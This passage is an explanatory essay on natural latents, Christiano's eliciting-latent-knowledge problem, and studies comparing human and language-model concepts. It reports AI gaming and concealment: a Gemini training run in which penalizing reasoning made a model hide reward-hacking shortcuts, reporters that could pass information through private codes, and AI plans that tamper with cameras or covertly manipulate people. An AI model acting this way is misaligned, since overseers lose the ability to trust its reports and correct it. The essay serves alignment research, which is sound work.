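Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short. The mediation error is the mutual information that the observables still share given the mediator. The redundancy errors are the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains after seeing each observable alone. The theorem then becomes

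H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(*X*₁;*X*₂|Λ) + H(Γ|*X*₁) + H(Γ|*X*₂).

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* proves the theorem with the ordinary rules of information theory instead of the paper's diagrams. In one such argument, someone who knows Λ and then sees *X*₁ has at most H(Γ|*X*₁) bits of uncertainty left about Γ, so *X*₁ must have removed the rest of their uncertainty. The amount it removed is at most the information *X*₁ gives about *X*₂ plus the uncertainty about Γ that remains once *X*₂ is known, which are the other two terms.

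Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches give different medians only about 2% of the time.

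Let Γ be the median of the first batch. That batch determines Γ exactly, so one redundancy error is zero. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Γ, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the formula, the bias therefore determines Γ to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's main calculation counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

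### Why the river categories have no exact natural latent

Suppose Alice and Bob study the two agents in the river example. Every day they record the observables, which are the sender's category ({1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}) and the receiver's ({1,2,3} or {4,5,6}).

A redundant latent must have the same value whichever record you compute it from, so it can distinguish only between categories of the common coarsening. Here the common coarsening has just one category, so the latent is a constant. Conditioning on a constant leaves the records with 0.667 bits of mutual information, so the latent doesn't mediate between them, and no exact natural latent exists.

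Alice might therefore use the sender's category as her latent, while Bob uses the receiver's. Both latents mediate, and both models make the same predictions, but neither latent determines the other. When Bob's latent is "low", Alice's could be {1,2} or {3,4}.

The table compares four candidates for a shared concept, with all figures in bits:

| Candidate | Information it carries | Dependence it leaves unexplained | Uncertainty about it given the sender's category | Uncertainty about it given the receiver's category |
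|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the level is in {5,6} | 0.918 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.459 |
| The receiver's category | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| The sender's category | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives a rule that connects these columns. The last two figures in each row add up to the information the candidate carries, minus the 0.667 bits that the observables share, plus the dependence the candidate leaves unexplained. An exact natural latent would have zeros in the last three columns, so it would carry exactly 0.667 bits. The only concept that each record determines on its own carries no information, so no exact natural latent exists here.

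The receiver's category is the best of the four for keeping the largest error small. If we take it as Γ, the approximate theorem guarantees that any mediator determines it to within a third of a bit. The sender's category is a mediator that leaves exactly this much uncertainty about it, so the guarantee can't be improved here.

The problem disappears if the receiver's boundary moves so that "low" covers {1,2} and "high" covers {3,4,5,6}. Common information then equals mutual information, and the receiver's category is an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows that this equality is the general condition for an exact natural latent to exist.

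### How noise limits shared concepts

A little noise can break this condition. *Two Classical Answers* describes two observables that are copies of one fair coin toss, so the toss is an exact natural latent. If one copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh toss, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the common information falls to zero and there is no longer an exact natural latent. Any useful version of the theory therefore has to be approximate.

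Some errors also do not shrink as the agents learn more. Suppose Alice and Bob see separate long runs of flips of Carol's coin, of equal length. The bias explains everything that their runs have in common. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* measures redundancy here by how much Bob's run would add to what Alice knows about the bias. His run would double her sample and halve the variance of her estimate, which would add half a bit of information however long the runs are.

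Alice already has most of the concept, because a run of 1,000 flips supplies about 4.4 bits about the bias and she is missing only half a bit. Longer runs would give her more information without increasing the missing part.

This measure of redundancy is looser than the original, so it allows latents like the bias, which no finite run of flips can determine exactly. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that if a latent is approximately natural in this looser sense, some other latent is approximately natural in the strict sense. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in the proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, then used AI models to produce a computer-checked proof that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's. Others have since reduced this factor to 96 and shown that it can't be less than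 1.948.

A factor of 96 is still too large to give a useful bound for the coin. The bias has a total error of about 1 bit, half a bit from each side, so the proof guarantees only that the strict latent's error is at most about 96 bits. With runs of 1,000 flips, even a constant would have an error of only about 3.9 bits.

### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail badly if the agents' predictions differ slightly, as Wentworth and Lorell themselves found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Alice and Bob observe a million random bits going into a cable and a million bits coming out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it's broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰,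 or about one in a quadrillion.

Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. But Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is a constant, because he sees almost no connection to explain. Both latents meet the two conditions almost perfectly, yet Bob's gives no information about Alice's.

Several readers objected that reasonable agents should behave this way, because Alice and Bob disagree about something important. A short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change a scientist's concepts. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the problem the main remaining loophole, but they reply that the agents could settle such differences by experiment. One transmission would be enough here. If the output matched the input, Bob would have to accept that the cable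 works, because a broken cable would produce a match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This reply is convincing for cables but less so for events that nobody can test in advance. It also leaves a difficulty when one agent is more able than the other, because the one that knows more will usually make better predictions. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world where the two agents still agree.

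One partial repair is a method of constructing latents that limits how far apart they can be when predictions differ, but the limit weakens as the number of observables grows. Another is a version of the theory, presented in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, that replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A reviewer criticized that work for lacking rigorous examples of such latents.

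The agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe. If Carol treats every flip as a separate observable, no single flip reveals much about the coin's bias. If she groups the flips into two batches of 1,000, each batch gives a good estimate. Whether the bias is approximately natural therefore depends on the grouping. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

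Demski was describing a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat, which treats concepts as a way of organizing information so that an agent can answer questions without retrieving more than it needs. Eisenstat proves that two agents who do this efficiently will have approximately equivalent concepts. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the equivalence of two natural latents is a special case of this result. Eisenstat's theory can also handle several levels of concepts, such as clusters of points within larger clusters. But *Condensation and Relevance* explains that both theories assume the agents' models already correspond on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

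This assumption is reasonable for two people reading the same thermometers, but it is much stronger for agents who perceive the world through different categories, because they need to agree on something close to what they are trying to translate.

### A translation that nobody can find

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Suppose Bob's latent is an encrypted record of the gas's temperature. It determines the temperature, so the theorem is satisfied, but Alice can't read it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work hard to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

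The conditions are more useful for checking a proposed translation than for finding one. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* considers a researcher who suspects that certain activity inside a neural network represents the bias of a die. If this activity mediates between two sets of rolls, and the researcher can estimate it from either set, then it must be approximately equivalent to what Alice calls the bias. The researcher would still need to work out where in the network to look. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, a co-author replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

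Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect agents to use natural latents on their own. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so a system with little memory could save space by using it to predict one observable from another. A system with faulty sensors would also benefit from tracking something it can recover from any one of them. These are intuitions about what efficient systems tend to do, and the theorem doesn't prove them.

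The theorem also does not imply that an agent with a translation has any reason to share it. Even if the warden's model of the river contained every concept the campers use, she would still have an incentive to send them only three coarse messages.

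## AI systems that answer questions in human terms

The translatability theorem gives conditions under which an AI's model of the world determines the concepts that people use. An AI whose model meets these conditions could answer people's questions from its own understanding, but it could also answer by working out what people would believe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both methods in 2021. The two methods give the same answer to nearly every question that people can check, so it is hard to train an AI to answer from its own understanding.

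### Two rules for answering

In Christiano's model, a person's world-model has a set of possible states *S*, probabilities *P* for those states, and a function *O* that gives what the person would observe in each state, such as a video. The AI has its own states *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and observation function *O*′. The two sets of states may look nothing alike, but the person and the AI receive the same observations. Questions have a clear meaning only in the person's model. Answer(*q*, *p*) is the correct answer to question *q* if the person's states have probabilities *p*.

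To answer from its own understanding, the AI needs a map *c* from its states to the person's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI whose model records what is at every point in space. A person wants to know whether a diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The map finds the diamond's position and looks up which of the three places contains it. This loses detail, but the AI never has to guess which description applies, because its categories are finer than the person's.

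The intended rule is

Intended(*q*, *o*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *o*))),

where *o* is the observation. The AI infers the state in its own model, maps the result into the person's states and answers from there. The human-inference rule is

Human(*q*, *o*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *o*)).

Under this rule, the AI reports what a perfect reasoner with the person's world-model would conclude from the same observation. The AI doesn't need the map to do this.

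Suppose someone asks whether there is a cat in a room, and a video shows one. The person considers a real cat 500 times as likely as a hacked camera showing a fake one, and so is 99.8% sure that the cat is real. The video also contains a faint pattern of noise, which means nothing in the person's model. In the AI's model, the pattern is a trace of editing software that appears in every fake video but in only one in 10,000 genuine ones. This lowers the odds of a real cat from 500:1 to 1:20, so the AI is 95% sure that the video is fake, although both it and the person have reasoned correctly from the same pixels.

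| What is happening | What the video shows | Answer under the intended rule | Answer under the human-inference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | A cat | Yes | Yes |
| The room is empty | An empty room | No | No |
| The room is empty, and someone has faked the video badly | A cat with a visible seam around it | No | No |
| The room is empty, and someone has faked the video well | A cat and some faint noise | No | Yes |

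The rules differ only in the last row. An answer under the human-inference rule is babbling to a person who has watched the video and thought about it carefully, because it never changes what they believe. The answer would still save time for someone who hadn't watched the video, so an AI that used this rule could seem helpful for years.

### Why training may favor the human-inference rule

Suppose people label 1,000 questions to train the AI and get 10 wrong because those questions involve tampering they can't see. An AI that uses the intended rule then matches 990 labels, while one that uses the human-inference rule matches all 1,000. If training rewards matching the labels, those 10 errors make it favor the human-inference rule, which gives the same wrong answers.

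| What happens to the 10 questions | Intended rule matches | Human-inference rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler's mistakes stay in | 990 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Someone removes the questions | 990 of 990 | 990 of 990 |
| Someone corrects the labels | 1,000 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |

Removing the 10 questions only makes the rules tie. Christiano and colleagues mostly consider this easier case, in which the labels contain no mistakes. They argue that even a tie is worrying, because nobody can tell which rule training will produce.

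*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so training may favor the simpler of the two rules. But it isn't clear which rule is simpler. The human-inference rule requires a copy of the person's world-model, which stays the same size however capable the AI becomes. The intended rule requires the map *c*, which may grow without any obvious limit. For example, an AI that reasoned about fields and particles might need a very long definition of "two people in the room".

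A rough calculation suggests that a few mistakes by the labeler matter less than the complexity of the map, and that collecting more labels with the same blind spot makes the problem worse. Suppose training chose the rule with the shortest total description, counting the rule and a list of the labels it gets wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000, so a list of 10 takes about 78 bits. Training would choose the intended rule over one that reproduces the labeler's mistakes if the intended rule's description were more than 78 bits shorter, which is about ten characters of text. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 81,000 bits shorter. Real training only loosely resembles this model.

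A 2023 study by Burns and others, described by Harris and colleagues, offers some evidence that models can overcome their teachers' errors. Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones became more accurate than the weaker models. They corrected more errors if they first had some unsupervised training related to the task, perhaps because this made the right concept stand out. But they also copied some of the errors. Harris and colleagues expect errors to persist when they follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, and answering with "whatever a person would believe" is also a simple pattern.

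### What the intended rule leaves out

Even the intended rule can convey only what the person's model can express. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, translating from one to the other discards which bacteria are where. The person learns that Alice is sick but finds her sickness unpredictable.

This can lead to a decision loss. Suppose Alice has one of two equally likely infections, and the person has a red pill that cures one and a blue pill that cures the other. The AI can truthfully say "Alice is sick", but the person still has to guess between the pills and fails to cure her half the time. The person could instead ask whether Alice will be well tomorrow if she takes the red pill. The AI can answer this without mentioning bacteria, and its answer removes the loss by showing the person which pill to choose.

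Christiano argues that much the same is true of far more dangerous cases. In his example, an AI plans to build machines too small for the person's model to represent. The machines could easily overpower humanity, and computers made from them are really steering events. But when the AI translates the start of this plan into the terms of the person's model, people seem to be in control. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it probably isn't, because events that people can't describe matter only if they have consequences that people can describe.

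For instance, the machines might slightly bias seemingly random events in people's brains, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. People have no concept of the machines, but they understand choices and paperclips, so they could ask the AI whether anything is biasing their choices towards making paperclips. The AI might be unable to answer if it looks only a few weeks ahead and the harm takes decades. Christiano replies that an AI that causes such harm, or could prevent it, must be reasoning about long-term effects, and people could try to extract that reasoning. If the reasoning takes place in computers made from the tiny machines, the AI must either be simulating those computers or have some reason to expect what they will do, and people could try to translate that. Beyond this, people need only stay safe, keep their options open and leave the rest to their better-informed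 future selves.

The weakest premise is that harm requires reasoning that people could extract. Natural selection gave tobacco plants a poison that attacks insects' nerves, though plants cannot reason about nerves. Similarly, training could give an AI a habit of manipulating people because manipulation earned high scores, even if nothing in the AI represents the long-term result.

The argument also requires people to ask the right question. If a supposedly random event comes out one way 50.5% of the time, it takes about 40,000 observations to detect the bias at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Asking the AI is much quicker, but choices could be tilted in countless ways, and people may not think to ask about the one that matters. They could ask a more general question, such as whether anything is influencing them in a way they would object to if they understood it. To answer, the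 AI has to predict what people would think after learning concepts they don't yet have.

People may also care about things they can't yet describe. If the tiny machines could suffer, their suffering might have no consequences in the person's model. If people kept their options open, they could stop the suffering once they understood it, but they couldn't undo it.

None of Christiano's reassurance applies to an AI that uses the human-inference rule. If someone asked it whether something was biasing people's choices toward paperclips, it would say no, because a person watching would conclude that nothing was. Christiano accepts this and treats misleading observations as the remaining problem.

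### Proposals and counterexamples

*Eliciting latent knowledge* presents that problem through an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI can then choose actions that produce reassuring video, including replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They call a reporter that uses the intended rule a direct translator, and one that uses the human-inference rule a human simulator.

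"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the search for a training method as a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which it would produce a human simulator. Any possible situation counts, however unlikely, because the goal is a method that works even in the worst case. A counterexample therefore shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker claim than that it usually fails.

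One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool another person who is watching, and then label what really happened. This would correct the 10 wrong labels in the earlier example. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated the observer would give the same wrong answer, and training would penalize it. The breaker replies with a simulator that reasons better than the observer and checks all 100 flaws. Its answers would match the operator's labels, which can penalize a human simulator only for missing things that some person understands. It would fail later if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person's world-model contains.

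*ELK prize results* describes a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the original report. The center invited the public to play the builder, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The paper gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that relies on continuity. In his example, a robber commits a series of thefts, each time putting up a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft it takes about two milliseconds and goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator reports all ten thefts, while a human simulator reports nine and then says that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Training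 could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. But the predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them would be a tiny internal change that reversed a fact, so a direct translator's answers would also have to change abruptly.

Many entrants wanted to reward a reporter for giving answers that help another AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answers about a real diamond and a perfect fake, so its answers don't show which one the predictor's internal state represents. A direct translator's answers do, but a human simulator could also convey this through a code. It could use a private convention to vary its phrasing, or to choose its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the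 far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave full prizes only to proposals that made the simplest codes difficult, and even those proposals were vulnerable to subtler codes. Lewis's signaling game gives a reason to expect this, since any code that works earns the same reward.

### Tests on language models

Other entrants proposed training an AI on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, each labeled with the evaluator who made it. The AI might then extrapolate to the judgments of an evaluator who is never wrong. The Alignment Research Center objected that the AI might learn how each evaluator produces judgments, and behave badly when told about an evaluator who could never have existed.

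Harris and colleagues tested a small version of this idea. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, using a deliberately flawed reward. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and described how suggestible the evaluator was. Some models saw a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility. They were then tested with a label of 0%, which never occurred in training. On average, these models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with scrambled labels. Results varied a lot between runs, with six of the nine succeeding and three failing.

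This extrapolation was not demanding. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the models had encountered evaluators who rewarded honesty. They only had to learn which evaluators those were. The result also provides little evidence about coarse concepts, because anyone can check a one-digit sum.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained models on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then prompted them to write unbiased ones. Before this training, the original model was even-handed 82% of the time. Training reduced this to 49.8% without the labels and 64.8% with them, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

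Some methods avoid human labels altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents one that searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where the model was much better than people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people reached 60%. But the method failed when the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model's existing concept of a good poem was different, and without labels it could not learn what the researchers meant.

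Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised elicitation methods in cases where something stands out more to a model than truth does. For each math problem, they gave Llama 3.1 models a correct and an incorrect solution, and wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The methods became much less accurate because they tended to pick the solution the character agreed with. Most methods also sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.

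Requiring labels to be logically consistent can't prevent a search from finding a human simulator. If one of two contradictory statements is true, the other is false. Likewise, a character who agrees with one should disagree with the other. The property "a person would believe this" therefore passes the same consistency test as truth.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, such as safe computer commands with few or no malicious ones, and sets that mixed math with political opinions that have no factual answer. No method worked reliably on any of these problems, and combining methods helped only partly. The study used fairly old models, which had to answer without reasoning step by step, so newer ones may do better. The right concept was also one that people and models share, and finding one that people lack is presumably harder.

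### What the signaling models predict

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. People will also ask AI systems about borderline cases, and the signaling models suggest what to expect there.

Suppose Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, and someone asks an AI whether she is sick. The AI may understand her condition perfectly, but neither "sick" nor "not sick" describes it very well. If the AI groups such conditions together, it has a straddling category, because people would count some of them as sickness and others not. If it has to choose a word, its choice will probably depend on irrelevant details, such as how the person phrases the question. But its answers to more precise questions, such as whether Alice will start coughing, should stay the same. That consistency would distinguish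 a mismatch of concepts from ignorance, which would make the precise answers unreliable too.

Forcing an AI to answer yes or no should do the most harm in borderline cases, but accuracy scores may not show that harm. In the river example, silence on {3,4} was better than a coin toss only for a receiver who had an alternative to guessing. Letting an AI say "it doesn't clearly fit either description" should likewise help mainly people who have another option, such as ordering a second test. A benchmark that records only whether people's final guesses are right would not measure this benefit.

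Scoring can also teach an AI not to answer "I can't tell". Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "I can't tell" scores *r*. An AI that is *p* sure of its best guess does better by guessing whenever *p* is greater than *r*. At {3,4}, *p* is 1/2, so the AI will guess if *r* is 0.4 or lower. The best value of *r* is the payoff the receiver can get without an answer. If the receiver can inspect the river for a payoff of 0.8, *r* should be 0.8, and the AI will guess only when a guess is worth more than an inspection.

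A true answer can also conceal a danger. Suppose an engineer asks an AI whether a proposed repair is routine. There are 100 equally likely repairs that the engineer would call routine, and one of them will cause an accident that costs 100. Precautions cost 2. If the AI calls all 100 routine, accidents cost the engineer an average of 1 per repair, which isn't enough to justify precautions every time.

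| What the AI says about the dangerous repair | True by the engineer's definition | Average cost per repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Routine" | Yes | 1.00 |
| "Not routine" | No | 0.02 |
| "Routine, but take precautions" | Yes | 0.02 |

If the AI were graded only on whether its statements were true, the first and third answers would get full marks. Grading it only on costs would not distinguish the second answer from the third, and could produce an AI that uses "not routine" to mean "dangerous", much as the sender in the dangerous-level example said "low" only at level 3. This suggests grading the AI on both truth and costs, and letting it add a warning. As with the pills, the engineer could also avoid the problem by asking whether to take precautions.

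### When the problem is the incentive

An AI may also withhold a distinction that people would understand, as the warden did. Better translation doesn't help in that case, but changing the AI's incentives should change what it reports.

Google made such a change by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But the shortcuts continued, and the share of them that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

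*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

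A lack of concepts can't explain the decline, because the model at first mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts in words that people understood, and that share fell only in the run with the penalty. The model may not have been trying to hide anything, since training could have made certain words less likely. Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any model it released, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. But anyone who relied on the reasoning to track how often the model took shortcuts would have concluded that it was taking fewer when it was taking more.

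## How far the categories of people and language models differ

Even an AI with no incentive to withhold anything may mislead people if its concepts differ from theirs. Researchers measure this difference by asking people and models the same questions, or by giving them a task that they can complete only if they understand each other. If their answers don't match, their categories may differ. But they may also have the same categories and use a word differently, or one of them may have made a mistake, such as describing the wrong object. Explaining a word can help with a difference in usage, but it doesn't prevent mistakes.

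Concepts also differ between people, so a mismatch between a person and a model is notable only if it is larger than the usual mismatch between two people.

### How much people differ from one another

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs of the nine other animals. For each pair, they said which animal was more similar to a finch and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. They answered every question twice.

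When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues used this figure to count the variants of each concept. Their statistical model groups people who agree with one another about as often as a person agrees with themselves, and it adds groups only when the answers justify them. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

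To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count species. If many clusters contain only one person, there are probably other clusters that nobody in the sample belongs to. Suppose 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The basic formula adds 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen variants. A refined version of the formula gave estimates of about 5 to 50 variants per word. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants, although their direct counts for animals start at five.

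People often held different variants. The chance that two random people shared one was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on 50% of answers on average, and on as few as 33% for some words. These agreement rates are hard to interpret, because two people picked at random will agree on a question with two options at least about half the time, however opinion divides.

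In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the number of variants was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%.

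The exact counts are doubtful partly because people may have remembered their first answer when the same question came up again. This would make them look more consistent than they are, and the method would then assign different concepts to people who share one. The experiments also didn't test where people draw boundaries. Two people could agree about which birds are finches and still disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale. Boundaries vary too. When the linguist William Labov asked people to tell cups from bowls in 1973, they disagreed most about the unusual shapes.

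### Same boundaries, different examples

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used the original studies, by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, to test more than 40 language models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is. Shani and colleagues could test only open models because they needed the list of numbers that a model uses internally to represent each word.

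The researchers first checked whether the models' representations recover the human categories. They grouped items with similar representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the representations that enter a model's first layer and about 0.55 for the best layer inside it. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equaled or beat the scores of models a hundred times larger.

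The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name. A typical bird, for example, should be close to "bird". They then compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The layers that best separated categories matched people's ratings less well than the input representations did.

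A model can do well on one test and badly on the other because two speakers can agree on a category's boundary without agreeing on its typical members. Suppose Ann and Bob both use "low" for river levels 1, 2 and 3, but Ann thinks of 1 as a typical low level and Bob thinks of 3. They will always agree on whether the river is low. But if Ann reports that it is low and Bob has to guess the level, he will tend to guess too high. A test of boundaries can't detect this error, because it comes from the details that a listener fills in.

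Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models trade detail for simplicity. Their score for a set of categories is

*L* = I(*X*;*C*) + average squared distance of each item from the center of its category,

where I(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that an item's category *C* carries about which item *X* it is. A lower score means a more efficient grouping. The models' own clusters always scored lower than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep categories that are less efficient but richer in meaning.

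Distances in a language model's own representations give only weak evidence that human categories are inefficient. The clustering method chooses groups to make exactly those distances small, so human categories would probably score worse even if they were perfectly efficient for people. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the usual test, which takes meanings from human perception. For example, it treats two shades of color as similar if people have trouble telling them apart. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) find that some language models can develop human-like categories through the same principle of efficiency that explains people's, although other leading models settle on simpler systems.

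The typicality result may also depend on looking at representations instead of answers. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models directly about things such as how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature. Their answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.84. This shows that some models encode a good deal of information about what category members are usually like, although that isn't the same as typicality. Finer comparisons remain difficult, at least for small models. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested in Italian whether models could pick which of two examples of a category comes to people's minds more readily. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small Llama model was right 47% of the time when the two examples were closest and 61% when they were furthest apart.

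Newer models also agree with people more when they rate words than when they list the words' properties. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared 21 models, including GPT-5.4, with people on the meaning of abstract words. The strongest models came close to the human ceiling when they rated words on 14 scales. But when the models had to list properties themselves, the correlation with people's lists was at most about 0.38, compared with a ceiling of 0.97. Models and people seem to differ more in which properties they mention than in where they draw boundaries. That would matter for an AI that writes reports, because the AI decides what to include.

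### Describing objects to each other

Conversation gives both sides a chance to overcome differences between their categories. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, gave pairs of partners pictures of 12 baskets that had no obvious names. The director saw the baskets in a certain order and described them by text message. The other partner, who could ask questions, had to find them in a larger set and put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds. Any AI partner was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

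| Director | Partner | Baskets placed correctly in the first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4 points |
| AI | AI | 92% | −5 points |
| AI | Person | 85% | −15 points |
| Person | AI | Below 80% | −1 point (not statistically significant) |

The steep fall when the AI described baskets to a person was partly due to mistakes that better wording could not have fixed. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described one that wasn't the target. When one person objected that they had already placed the basket, the model replied that this was correct and moved on.

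When both partners were people, they usually shortened a description that had worked and used it again. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to people, it kept adding new details even after a successful description. A listener could easily have thought the new details described a different basket.

Reasoning may prevent some of the errors. With reasoning turned on, two copies of GPT-5.2 placed 92% to 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round. However, Zeng and colleagues ran at most two games at each setting and didn't repeat this test with people.

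Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a simpler game with GPT-5. Partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams (abstract figures made of geometric shapes) for the other to identify, and learned after each of 50 turns whether the choice was right. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for two people and from 56% to 99% for two copies of GPT-5. When a person played with GPT-5, it rose only from 54% to about 70%.

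People and GPT-5 described the figures very differently. People tended to say what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, and 68% of the messages between two people relied on such likenesses. Only 5% of the messages between two copies of GPT-5 did, because GPT-5 mostly described the shapes and their positions. To test whether this difference explained the poor results, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use likenesses and keep its messages short. Its messages to people became about as short as those between two people, but accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below that of two people. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same instructions still understood each other very well.

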